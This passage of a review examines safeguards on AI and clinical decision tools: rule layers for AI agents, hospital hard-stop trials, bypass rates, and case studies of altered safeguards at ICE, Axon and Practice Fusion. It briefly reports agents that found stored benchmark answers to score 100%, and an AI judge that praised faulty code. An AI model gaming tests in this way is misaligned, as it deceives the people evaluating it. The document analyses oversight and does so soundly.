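| 128 agent plans, Hossain and colleagues | Nine fixed rules | 97 of 103 | 1 of 25 |
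| | NEXUS risk score alone | 39 of 103 | 0 of 25 |
| | Stronger learned classifier | 97 of 103 | 0 of 25 |
| 94 conversations, Lyu and colleagues | Rules using the model's answers | 11 of 13 | 39 of 81 |
| | AI judge | 11 of 13 | 23 of 81 |

The risk score's poor performance doesn't show that rules are better than learning. The score raised an alarm only above 0.70, and a retrained classifier using the same nine features caught as many unsafe plans as the rules did. However, the test may have been easy for the learned classifiers because they were trained on plans from the same templates as the test plans. Adding the risk score to the rules caught no more unsafe plans, but it correctly turned 35 requests for confirmation into outright blocks.

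Rules are good at finding exact values and forbidden actions, but they often miss unusual wording. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI that supports family caregivers, uses fixed text patterns that catch 60% to 70% of banned medical advice and similar violations. A treatment suggestion phrased as a polite question can get past these patterns, so an AI judge handles such cases.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also did better than NEXUS on the 200 unfamiliar plans, scoring 0.956 to NEXUS's 0.881 on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It took about 1.2 seconds per plan, thousands of times longer than NEXUS but still fast enough for triage.

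AI judges have their own weaknesses. Wahi describes one that gave 4 out of 5 to software containing real passwords and code that silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive.

Fixed rules are easiest to explain to an auditor, who can rerun them on the logged values. A simple classifier with nine inputs is also fairly easy, because its weights show how much each input counted. An AI judge can give written reasons, but they may not be reliable. When Lyu and colleagues let their judge give reasons, it still called for a crisis number in 54 replies that already had one. Nobody has tested whether the records kept by a rule layer help an independent auditor find mistakes.

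### None of the tests includes an administrator

None of the five main studies tests what happens when an administrator edits, weakens or disables the rule layer, although this is the main threat when a hospital controls its own safeguards. Hossain and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can't change the safety rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun want organisations to write their own rules, because some accept more risk than others. Jin and colleagues detected altered guardrail code in their security experiments, but those experiments didn't involve someone authorised to change settings.

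Some of the results still suggest how much damage such a person could do. Hossain and colleagues turned off parts of NEXUS to see what each contributed. With only the nine rules off, it caught 58 of 103 unsafe plans, down from 97. It also no longer interrupted any safe plans, so users would probably have thought the weaker version was an improvement.

A much smaller edit could stop NEXUS from enforcing a single rule. NEXUS labels each violation low, medium, high or critical, but its policy has no response to a low one. If an administrator changed a rule's label from critical to low, a plan that broke only that rule would go ahead unless its risk score reached 0.70. Nobody has measured how many unsafe plans this change would let through.

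A direct test would give someone ordinary permission to change settings and an incentive to halve escalations. Researchers could then count the dangerous outputs that got through and the days until an outside reviewer noticed. Hossain and colleagues have published their plans and code, so a first version on stored cases would need few resources.

The outside reviewer could also plant test cases. Wahi adds cases that a system can't pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came from agents that had found the stored answers to 47 contract cases. They scored 100%, even matching an absurd official answer, but only 68% when they couldn't reach the files. To test the triage tool, the reviewer could submit a fictitious patient whose mean pressure had stayed at 60 for 20 minutes. A final output of "discharge" would show that the rule was no longer working. The check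 would be reliable only if the hospital couldn't recognise the fictitious patient and restore the rule just for that case.

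## Hospital trials and field data on blocking rules

The controlled tests used invented cases, so they lacked the pressure of a real patient waiting for a drug while a rule delays the order. Hospital staff have worked under that pressure for decades. Prescribing software warns them about dangerous drug combinations, and infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a set rate, check each dose against a limit. Local staff configure many of these rules, and the software usually records each warning and the user's response. Hospitals are therefore the best place to see how safety rules work in daily use.

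Most of these rules check what people order or document, and none of the studies below applied a rule to an AI model's advice. This matters most for bypass rates, because doctors may defend their own orders more stubbornly than an AI model's suggestions. Other results should carry over better, because a block delays treatment and an outdated drug code disables a rule whether a person or an AI model proposed the treatment.

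### A near hard stop on warfarin

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) attributed the modest results of earlier drug-interaction alerts to prescribers' low response. The same team tested an apparent remedy in Philadelphia, a block that prescribers couldn't simply dismiss.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some kept doing so. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the alert the team added, which stopped the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in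 cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

Clinicians could get past the alert in two ways. They could phone the pharmacy, which made the alert a hard stop with outside approval, or they could enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The alert was only a "near" hard stop because the second route needed nobody's approval, but clinicians used that route for only seven alerts.

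The team randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to the block or to the usual phone call. For the phone-call group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared. A response counted as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near hard stop | Usual phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered the rule | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
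| Alerts, shown or silent | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians with the block had 88% lower odds of reordering the drug, after statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, 43% of alerts were followed by a reorder with the block, compared with 86.5% without it, which is still a large effect. The 55 clinicians triggered the alert three or four times each on average, so some of them probably kept trying to order the drug. The response was best in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

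The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial about six months into a planned seven because it judged the treatment delays caused by the block to be too serious. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians.

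Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The patients' records don't quite support this, since reviewers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But there were four delays among 52 patients, about one in thirteen, and a three-day gap in warfarin can lead to a stroke.

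Nobody counted the bleeding that the block prevented, so the trial can't show whether it did more good than harm. A rough calculation suggests the balance might be close. The groups differed by 44 percentage points, so the block may have spared about 23 of the 52 patients the combination. If one in twenty of those patients would otherwise have bled seriously (an invented figure), the block prevented about one serious bleed, compared with the four delays it caused. Many doctors would accept this if the delays were harmless, but fewer would if one of them had caused a stroke.

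### Infusion pumps with an optional safety library

A "smart" infusion pump contains a drug library, a list of medicines with dose limits. If a nurse enters a dose outside the limits, the pump warns the nurse or blocks the dose. Rothschild and colleagues (2005) ran a controlled trial of such pumps with heart-surgery patients, alternating periods with the safety software on and off. The rate of serious medication errors did not fall measurably while the software was on.

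How nurses used the pumps may explain much of this. They could bypass the library and program the pump by hand, and then no rule checked the dose. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, the pumps had no hard alerts and nurses frequently bypassed the soft ones. The pumps also couldn't deliver a bolus, a single fast dose, so nurses devised workarounds, some potentially dangerous.

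The result is therefore good evidence about optional dose limits, but it provides little evidence about whether limits work when a pump enforces them. The check did not meet the 1972 reference monitor requirement that it always be invoked, and better limits could not have helped a patient whose nurse never opened the drug library.

Later pumps fixed some of these faults, but AHRQ PSNet reports that Nuckols and colleagues found many preventable drug injuries in intensive care that the newer pumps had not stopped. In a comparison of older and newer pumps over 20,000 bed-days, much of the protection depended on local choices. The manufacturer suggested dose limits for more than 50 drugs, and each hospital modified them. The limits covered only continuous infusions, and nurses could still program the pump without using its drug library.

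A dose limit also doesn't account for the patient's condition. A normal dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure would pass the check even if the patient's pressure had already collapsed. AHRQ PSNet suggests connecting pumps to prescribing systems, laboratory results and vital signs. A rule could then catch such cases, but it would depend on more data feeds that could fail.

### What 32 studies of hard stops found

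*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews the research on hard stops in the strict sense. According to TechTarget's summary, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, most of the 32 included studies reported improvements, such as fewer blood clots in injured patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

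Only four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops directly. Hard stops did better in three of them, one of which showed a significant saving on duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients and found no difference. None of the four compared how many patients came to harm, which is the most important outcome.

In three of the ten studies that examined users' experience, acceptance of the hard stops was poor. Doctors at one hospital avoided a note template that forced them to state the purpose of chemotherapy. At another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often took the fastest route through it, even when the resulting record contradicted itself.

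Entering false data is the most worrying of these reactions for an override layer, because the rule then runs correctly on a wrong number. A soft stop would at least have recorded the true value and the bypass.

Hard and soft stops can also work together. *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts* (Balasuriya, Vyles and Bakerman, 2017) describes a children's intensive care unit that introduced tiered limits on drug doses. Alerts increased and prescribing errors fell. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes in the unit may have contributed.

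The evidence for warnings that don't interrupt the user is weaker. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, every study of these passive alerts reported positive results, but none was a randomised trial.

### How often clinicians bypass a rule, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians bypassed between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked bypasses against guidelines and the patient's record:

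| Type of alert | Bypasses that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Risks in older patients | 14.3% to 57% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |

These ranges are approximate, because the review also lists a study in which only 12% of the bypasses of kidney alerts were appropriate. In two studies of interaction alerts in intensive care units, from 2016 and 2017, reviewers judged 82% of the bypasses appropriate in one and none in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the difference probably comes from the rules, the patients and the standard each team applied.

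Five of the 23 studies looked for injuries after inappropriate bypasses, and Poly and colleagues report an increase in all five. The studies were observational, so sicker patients may have had both more bypasses and more injuries. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat every bypass as a false block.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports the largest set of figures, from a medical centre in Riyadh. The centre's software produced 4.4 million alerts in 31 months, and clinicians bypassed 95.2% of them. For inpatients, it produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 bypasses and judged 79% appropriate.

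The 79% isn't representative of all the centre's bypasses because the pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most alert types. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up about four-fifths of all bypasses but only 12% of the sample. Weighting each type by how often clinicians bypassed it raises the share of appropriate bypasses to about 87%. The remaining 13% would still be more than half a million questionable bypasses, but this estimate is very rough because the sample included only 37 duplicate-drug bypasses.

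The rarer alerts were more dangerous to dismiss. Reviewers approved only 23 of 37 bypasses of drug-allergy alerts, and 16 of 37 when the allergy was newly recorded. Allergy alerts made up less than 1% of the total, so a hospital that tracked only its overall bypass rate would hardly notice these cases.

The reasons clinicians gave were of little use to a reviewer. They chose "no reason selected" for 38% of bypasses. They typed their own reason 13,461 times, and about two-thirds of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A hash-chained log would protect such entries from tampering but would not make them informative.

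### A dismissed alert can still work

A high bypass rate doesn't prove that a rule has failed. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. In a randomised trial at 15 American clinics, the alert appeared when a family doctor opened the patient's chart and offered a prepared order for a suitable drug. The researchers called it a hard stop, but a doctor could close it by giving a reason or choosing "remind me next visit", so here it counts as a soft stop.

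Doctors bypassed the alert 59.6% of the time and deferred it another 14.6%. Yet they ordered treatment in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the group whose doctors never saw the alert, and their patients' blood pressure improved significantly more. Many doctors apparently read the advice, closed the window and followed the advice later. An administrator who wanted to remove the alert could have cited the 59.6% bypass rate and left out the improvement in blood pressure.

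The doctors' comments also show how little the alert's designers could foresee. Some patients had already had a dangerous reaction to the recommended drug. One doctor had never met the patient, and another demanded the removal of an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Deferring required no explanation, and doctors deferred some alerts again at the next visit.

In four cases, doctors seem to have signed a prepared order by mistake. One patient wrote to ask about a blood pressure drug on her list that she had never taken, and the doctor cancelled it. A triage tool that fills in "discharge" for the doctor to confirm could cause the same kind of error, and the patient would be less likely to catch it.

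### What each hospital switches on

Bypass rates cover only the alerts that appear, so American hospitals have used a simulation test to find dangerous orders that produce no alert. Staff enter harmful orders for fictitious patients and count how many the software flags.

Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) gives average scores from this test:

| Orders tested | Flagged in 2009 | Flagged in 2018 |
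|---|---|---|
| Drugs the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| All "advanced" checks together | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drugs unsuitable for the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After nine years of improvement, the average hospital's software still let through two in three simulated orders for a drug that was wrong for the patient's illness. The software scored excellently on allergies, but the simulation gives full credit for a warning that appears, even if everyone dismisses it. In Riyadh, clinicians bypassed 91% of allergy alerts.

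A hospital's score depends on its own choices as well as its vendor's. The Riyadh centre used a standard Cerner product, tailored many of the alerts, and set them all as soft stops. Within a year of installation, it switched off the alert that suggested replacing injections with tablets. The decision was defensible, because reviewers sampled 18 bypasses of that alert and judged them all appropriate. But another hospital using the same product could have kept that alert and switched off the allergy warning. Vendors can also let outside interests shape an alert, as Practice Fusion did with one about pain treatment.

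Few hospitals seem to know how well their own prescribing alerts work. For *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, researchers asked staff at Australian hospitals how effective their alerts were. Of the 17 people who answered, eight were negative, seven were neutral and two were positive. None offered evidence about their own system.

### Rules that stop without anyone noticing

People complain when a rule fires too often. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that a rule that fires too rarely can go undetected for long periods. Common causes are changes to data codes, medical terms or software outside the rule. The amiodarone failure described by Wright, Ai and colleagues in 2018 was of this type.

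Rules can also malfunction because of how they handle the route by which a patient takes a drug. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, including rules that fired wrongly and rules that failed to fire. A common mistake was to include routes that don't carry the drug into the bloodstream. For example, a rule might remind doctors to start a steroid unless the patient is already taking one. If its list of routes includes skin creams, the reminder won't appear for a patient who uses a steroid cream for a rash.

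Investigations at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found similar gaps in the notices that tell doctors about test results. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes a clinician who had changed the settings to receive notices only for abnormal results. One laboratory test had no threshold for "abnormal", so the software never flagged its results. Neither setting was unreasonable alone, but together they led the clinician to miss an abnormal result. In other cases, staff used deactivated radiology codes, and no notice went out.

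*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of faulty clinical software, quotes a 2016 study in which Wright and others judged hospitals' existing testing and monitoring inadequate to catch such malfunctions before they reach users.

One simple safeguard is to watch for rules that go quiet, but it works only for rules that fire often. If a working rule fires independently at an average rate of λ times a week, the chance of hearing nothing for t weeks is:

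P(silence) = e^(−λt)

A working rule that averages ten alerts a week has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of not firing in a given week, so a reviewer should investigate a week without alerts at once. Riyadh's alert for the cancer drug vincristine fired only 17 times in 31 months. A working rule that fires this rarely has about a 5% chance of not firing for five and a half months, and a reviewer who waited that long before suspecting a fault might leave patients unprotected throughout. Checking a rare rule with a planted test patient is much quicker.

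### Finding the rules that misfire

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, developed a way to find faulty alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They used six months of data from 2023 to examine about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user, excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all bypasses.

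The team ranked the alerts by how often users took no action, plotted the trend for each, and showed the worst ones to a panel of more than thirty specialists. When the panel couldn't explain an alert, the team interviewed the people who had built it and those who had to respond to it.

Nurses took no action on 98% of the 141,431 appearances of an alert prompting them to arrange a suicide assessment. The panel traced this to the alert's design, which relied on old entries in the patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. Users also dismissed 99% of the 303,166 alerts about unverified home medications, which could fire when a doctor opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

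Eight of the eleven alerts had stable firing rates, but the rates of the other three had risen sharply. One of the three warned that a patient with an infection wasn't under the right isolation precautions. Bypasses of this alert jumped in April 2023, mostly at one location. The technical group found no error in its logic and no change to its code, so a signature check on the rule file would have found nothing wrong. But the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time, and the rule no longer fitted its practice.

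This method works well for finding alerts that waste people's time, but much less well for finding a rule that has stopped firing, because the team started from the alerts that fired most. The team looked for sharp changes in either direction, so it could have noticed a frequent alert becoming rare, but a rare alert that stopped firing would never have reached the list.

Some of the worst alerts also couldn't simply be removed. Nurses dismissed prompts about planning a patient's discharge 86% of the time, but the panel said that regulations required these prompts. A hospital can keep such an alert for years as proof of compliance, even though it rarely changes what anyone does.

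### Choosing which rules to make impassable

Staff often ignore rules they can dismiss, and the pump trial suggests that an optional safeguard may have no measurable effect. Rules they can't dismiss change behaviour far more but can also hold back a drug that a patient needs. The choice between the two should depend mainly on what happens to the patient when the rule is wrong.

Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example was blocking prescriptions of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A doctor has almost no good reason to prescribe it to her, and a delay would do her little harm. The warfarin block didn't meet this standard because some patients urgently needed the antibiotic, and its form of break-glass access, a call to the pharmacy,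 didn't prevent the delays.

By the same reasoning, the low-pressure rule in the triage tool is a better candidate for a hard stop than the warfarin rule. If it wrongly blocks a discharge, the patient stays in the department until a senior doctor comes, and nobody withholds her treatment. The main harm is to other patients waiting for that doctor or bed, so the rule has to fire rarely. A rule that blocked the AI tool from recommending an antibiotic would need a much faster override, or should perhaps be a soft stop with a written reason.

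The hospital also needs to look for harm after it turns on a hard stop. Strom's team found the four delays because it checked every month for treatment the block had held up. An ordinary hospital would hear at once from doctors annoyed by the block, but it might never connect the block with a patient whose antibiotic came three days late.

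## Case reports: safeguards altered or switched off in use

Most of the hospital rules lost their effect by accident or because staff dismissed them one patient at a time. Organisations also deliberately weaken safeguards for everyone at once. US immigration authorities did this with a tool that recommended whom to detain, and years of litigation have revealed the edits almost one by one.

### A points system for detention

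US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport. The law requires it to hold some of them, such as people with certain convictions. It may release the others while their cases continue, and has to decide whether each person is dangerous or likely to disappear. Since January 2013, officers nationwide have used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help them decide.

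Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the tool from more than 1,700 pages of government records. The RCA adds up points that officials have assigned to facts about a person and looks up the totals in a table, without any machine learning. The government owned the tool and wrote its rules, so no outside party had to agree to a change.

An officer first asks about illness, pregnancy and other reasons why detention might be especially harmful. The software then checks whether the law requires detention, and calculates two scores:

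- **Public safety.** A conviction from the past five years adds 2 points if its severity is low, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if it is in the top category. Most older convictions count for less. In the original version, a total of 0 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.
- **Flight risk.** Having no stable address adds 2 points, for example, while living with close family subtracts 1. Originally, −5 or lower meant low risk and 2 or higher meant high risk.

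The two risk levels together produce one of four recommendations: release under supervision, detain but allow release on bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine". A bond is a deposit that the person loses by failing to appear. The original tool set the bond at $1,000 times the sum of the two scores, so someone with 12 points for public safety and −5 for flight risk would get a $7,000 bond.

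A supervisor makes the final decision and can depart from the recommendation, but has to write down a reason. A recommendation of "release" therefore worked much like a soft stop on detention, because a supervisor who wanted to hold a low-risk person had to justify it. "Supervisor to determine" required no justification for either choice. Moving people from "release" to that category removed the soft stop without ordering anyone's detention.

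### Nineteen versions in four years

Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the RCA. Many differed only slightly, but officials made major changes in January 2014 and February 2015, and another followed in June 2017. Their effect is easiest to see on one person. Suppose a man has two recent convictions for driving without a licence, one of which brought him to ICE's attention. He came to the country long before 2014 and has lived for years in a house he owns, with his family, including a child who is a US citizen. Under the published scoring rules, his results would be:

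| Version | Public safety | Flight risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 4, low | −5, low | Release |
| From January 2014 | 4, medium | −12, low | Supervisor to determine |
| From February 2015 | 0, low | −4, low | Release |
| From June 2017 | Any | Any | "Release" no longer available |

In January 2014 officials lowered the maximum score for low risk from 4 points to 3. This moved a man with two traffic offences from low to medium risk, although nothing about him had changed. In February 2015 they stopped counting most traffic offences, which was sensible because many states did not issue driving licences to people without legal status.

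The 2014 edit was a response to supervisors disagreeing with the tool. A month after the national launch, they were departing from its recommendation in 25% of cases. The tool recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, and supervisors chose it for 76%. The most common cause of disagreement was a flaw in the tool, which recommended bond in a fast-track deportation procedure where supervisors ordered detention without it. Officials later corrected this. Local custom also contributed to the disagreement. Some field offices automatically detained anyone arrested for drink-driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

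Headquarters told field offices that it expected the new scoring to bring "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The new scoring moved drug possession from low to moderate severity, so a single recent conviction now ruled out a recommendation of release. It also made some scores more lenient by halving the points for petty theft and giving more weight to family and a stable home.

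A high rate of disagreement is a good reason to review a rule, as it was with the hospital alerts. But in the better hospital studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked which side had been right. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE made such a check. None of the records they obtained showed that people released as low risk had committed crimes or disappeared more often than expected. ICE treated its supervisors' decisions as correct and adjusted the tool to match them.

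The 2015 edit instead followed President Obama's announcement of new deportation priorities, which officials built into the flight-risk score. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 added 14 points. Family, home and other ties could subtract at most 6, and a low-risk score could be no higher than 1, so no recent arrival could be rated a low flight risk, however settled. The edit also removed bond from the recommendations. A government may choose whom to deport first, but recent arrivals aren't necessarily more likely to miss a hearing, and the result was still labelled a "risk".

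### The removal of "release"

In June 2017, under President Trump, officials removed the program's option to recommend release. Accounts differ on what replaced it. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, the program now recommends detention for everyone, and officers must override it by hand to release anyone. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, believe that people with low scores got either a bond recommendation or "supervisor to determine". On both accounts, supervisors no longer had to explain why a low-risk person should stay in custody.

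Koulish and Evans analysed ICE's New York City cases. Their figures for people whom the law allowed ICE to release are as follows, with the 2015 and 2016 release rates calculated from their counts:

| Final decision | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detained without bond | 60% | 92% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Detained with bond | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Released | 26% | 6% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

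Most of the fall in releases came in 2015, two years before the edit that received the most attention. For people with low scores on both counts, however, the 2017 edit mattered more. ICE held 35% of them without bond in 2014, about two-thirds after the February 2015 edit, and all of them in 2018. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that, according to the complaint in a later lawsuit, the New York office released about 47% of low-risk people between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% from then until September 2019.

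The edit is unlikely to have caused the detentions, because the practice changed before the software did. In early 2017 the new administration told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Supervisors in New York then began to detain people whom the tool still recommended releasing. For people with a low public safety risk, the share of recommendations that supervisors rejected rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly after the new version arrived in June. ICE was also arresting more low-risk people than before. The edit probably made an existing practice easier to continue and removed the written objections that would have documented it.

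An auditor who tracked only the rate of disagreement would have wrongly seen an improvement in June 2017. The same could happen with the triage tool. If doctors keep discharging patients whom the low-pressure rule flags for escalation, the hospital can reduce its bypass rate to zero by lowering the rule's limit.

### Officers objected mostly to low scores

Adjusting a tool until its users stop objecting would be less harmful if they objected equally in both directions. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined this with data on 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. They compared how often officers recorded disagreement when the tool rated someone a low or a high risk to public safety:

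| Version | Low-risk cases | High-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use after the national launch | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Officers disagreed with the tool less often overall, as officials had wanted. But by 2016 they almost never disagreed when it rated someone dangerous, and still disagreed in one out of five cases when it didn't.

These figures compare risk ratings, not recommendations. A person with a low public safety score could still get a recommendation to detain because of flight risk, and some officers may have objected to that. The cases also differed in other ways, such as the mix of people each office was handling. The differences Koulish and Calvo could measure explained 8.7 points of the 18.6 percentage-point gap between the two groups in the later version. They attribute the other 9.9 points to a "punitive bias" among officers.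 That is possible, but the remainder would also include the effect of anything relevant that officers knew and the data didn't contain.

In September 2016, ICE officers suddenly began disagreeing with more of the tool's low-risk ratings after their union endorsed Donald Trump for president on a Monday. They disagreed with 43.5% of these ratings on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday, compared with about 26% in the surrounding weeks. The tool had not changed since the week before, and the facts of the cases are less able to explain this rise. Its size is uncertain because a table in the same paper implies a far lower average for those weeks, about 7%. If the direction is right, though, disagreement partly reflected the officers' politics, and an agency that retunes its rules to reduce disagreement builds those politics into them.

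### Secrecy and the courts

ICE put a summary of the RCA's results in each assessed person's file but did not give it to them, their lawyers, or the immigration judge who reviewed the detention. When Evans, Koulish and three colleagues asked for the scoring rules in 2014, the government replied that it had no relevant records. They sued, and signed a settlement the day before President Trump took office.

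The documents revealed that the software treated violating a protection order as a ground for compulsory detention, although Congress had not listed it as one. Evans and Koulish think this error may have denied thousands of people the bond recommendation they should have received. Nobody outside had been able to spot it, but an immigration lawyer would probably have noticed it as soon as the rules were public.

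The removal of "release" became widely known only when Reuters reported it in June 2018, a year after the edit. NYCLU requested records the next month and sued for them in December. In 2020, it used the data it obtained to join a public defenders' group in a class action against the New York office. About a month later, a federal judge ordered the office to assess each person individually. ICE denied that it had ever had a "no-release policy".

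Soon after the order, the plaintiffs returned to court and said that ICE was still using the altered tool, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. They reached a settlement with ICE in 2022 that guaranteed individual assessments, but in March 2025 they alleged that ICE had broken it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which relays a report by the legal news service Law360, they told the court that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. One release at that rate implies a total of only about 500 people. Most of the period fell under President Biden, so the practice seems to have outlasted the administration that began it. A judge has since ordered ICE to follow the settlement and extended the monitoring, according to The Bronx Defenders'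 *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. Most of this account comes from the plaintiffs, but the detention figures come from ICE's data.

### What could have stopped the 2017 edit

Signed policies and two-person approval inside ICE would have done little to prevent the change, because the agency's leadership wanted it. To prevent it, the software would have had to refuse to run any new version without a key held by someone outside ICE, such as a court-appointed monitor.

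Even that would depend on how the parties had defined a loosened rule, because ICE could have argued that a tool that never recommends release is stricter and therefore safer. The agreement would have had to name unnecessary detention as one of the harms the tool was meant to prevent.

An outside key also wouldn't have stopped supervisors from detaining people against the tool's recommendation, as they were already doing in the spring of 2017. To protect low-risk people, the tool would have had to block detention after a "release" recommendation unless someone outside the field office approved it. That would have taken much more power from the field office than locking the scoring rules.

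Exposing the edit would have been far easier. ICE's database already recorded the software's version number for every case, so the researchers could match changes in detention to changes in the software. The injunction came almost three years after the 2017 edit, but lawyers could have challenged the new version within days if ICE had also been required to send each new rule file to independent witnesses and publish it.

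The RCA is one tool in an agency under unusual political pressure, and the detailed figures after 2016 come from a single city, so they can't be used to estimate how often other organisations rewrite a safeguard to suit their staff. Nobody has published a test of the scores against what people did after release, so it is also unknown how many of the detained people would have missed a hearing or committed a crime.

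### Draft One: safeguards as customer settings

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser and many police body cameras, sells Draft One, an AI tool that uses a language model to turn body-camera audio into a draft police report. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and confirms that it is accurate. Unlike ICE, a police department that uses Draft One does not own the software. Axon runs it on its own servers, the arrangement that gives a deployer the least technical power.

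Axon nevertheless lets its customers control several safeguards through settings, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described in a July 2025 investigation. A department's administrators can decide whether finished reports disclose the use of AI, which kinds of incident the tool may write about, and how much of a draft the officer has to change. They can also switch on a check that inserts obvious errors into drafts to catch officers who sign without reading. These settings make it harder for an officer to skip the review, but they don't block false statements, and a department in a hurry can do without most of them.

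EFF mainly criticized Draft One's record-keeping. The log showed when an officer had used the tool, but departments had no easy way to list every report written with it, so an outside reviewer could hardly draw a sample. Draft One also didn't keep the model's original text after the officer had copied the report into the department's system and closed the window. If a report says a suspect reached for a weapon and the video shows otherwise, nobody can then tell whether the model invented the detail or the officer added it.

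An Axon product manager had explained in a public discussion that the company chose not to keep the drafts because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon has a respectable argument, since police don't usually keep drafts of reports they type themselves. But an officer who types a report is responsible for every sentence in it, whereas here the officer and the AI both write the text and the record shows only one author. California has since required police to keep the first draft of an AI-written report, so departments there can't lawfully use the product in the form EFF described.

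Axon could easily have prevented this. It controls the servers, so it could lock the disclosure in place for every customer and store every draft, and no local administrator could undo either. But it had a commercial reason not to. Keeping the draft in a hash-chained log would have revealed where a falsehood in a report came from, though it would not have stopped an officer from signing the report.

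EFF's investigation documents how the product worked but does not show that any department turned off a setting to hide something. No one can say how often the model's errors ended up in signed reports, because the drafts needed to measure that are missing.

### Practice Fusion: a vendor that sold its alerts

Giving a vendor full control avoids relying on customers to keep a safeguard, but the vendor can misuse that control. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, fully controlled the electronic records system it supplied to doctors' offices across the United States. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken money from an opioid manufacturer in return for an alert intended to increase prescriptions.

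An opioid manufacturer paid nearly $1 million for an alert that prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included opioids. The manufacturer's marketing staff helped decide what the alert said and which patients would trigger it, and the result did not follow accepted medical guidelines. To doctors, the alert looked like any other clinical advice. It ran from 2016 to 2019, during an epidemic of opioid deaths, and appeared about 230 million times.

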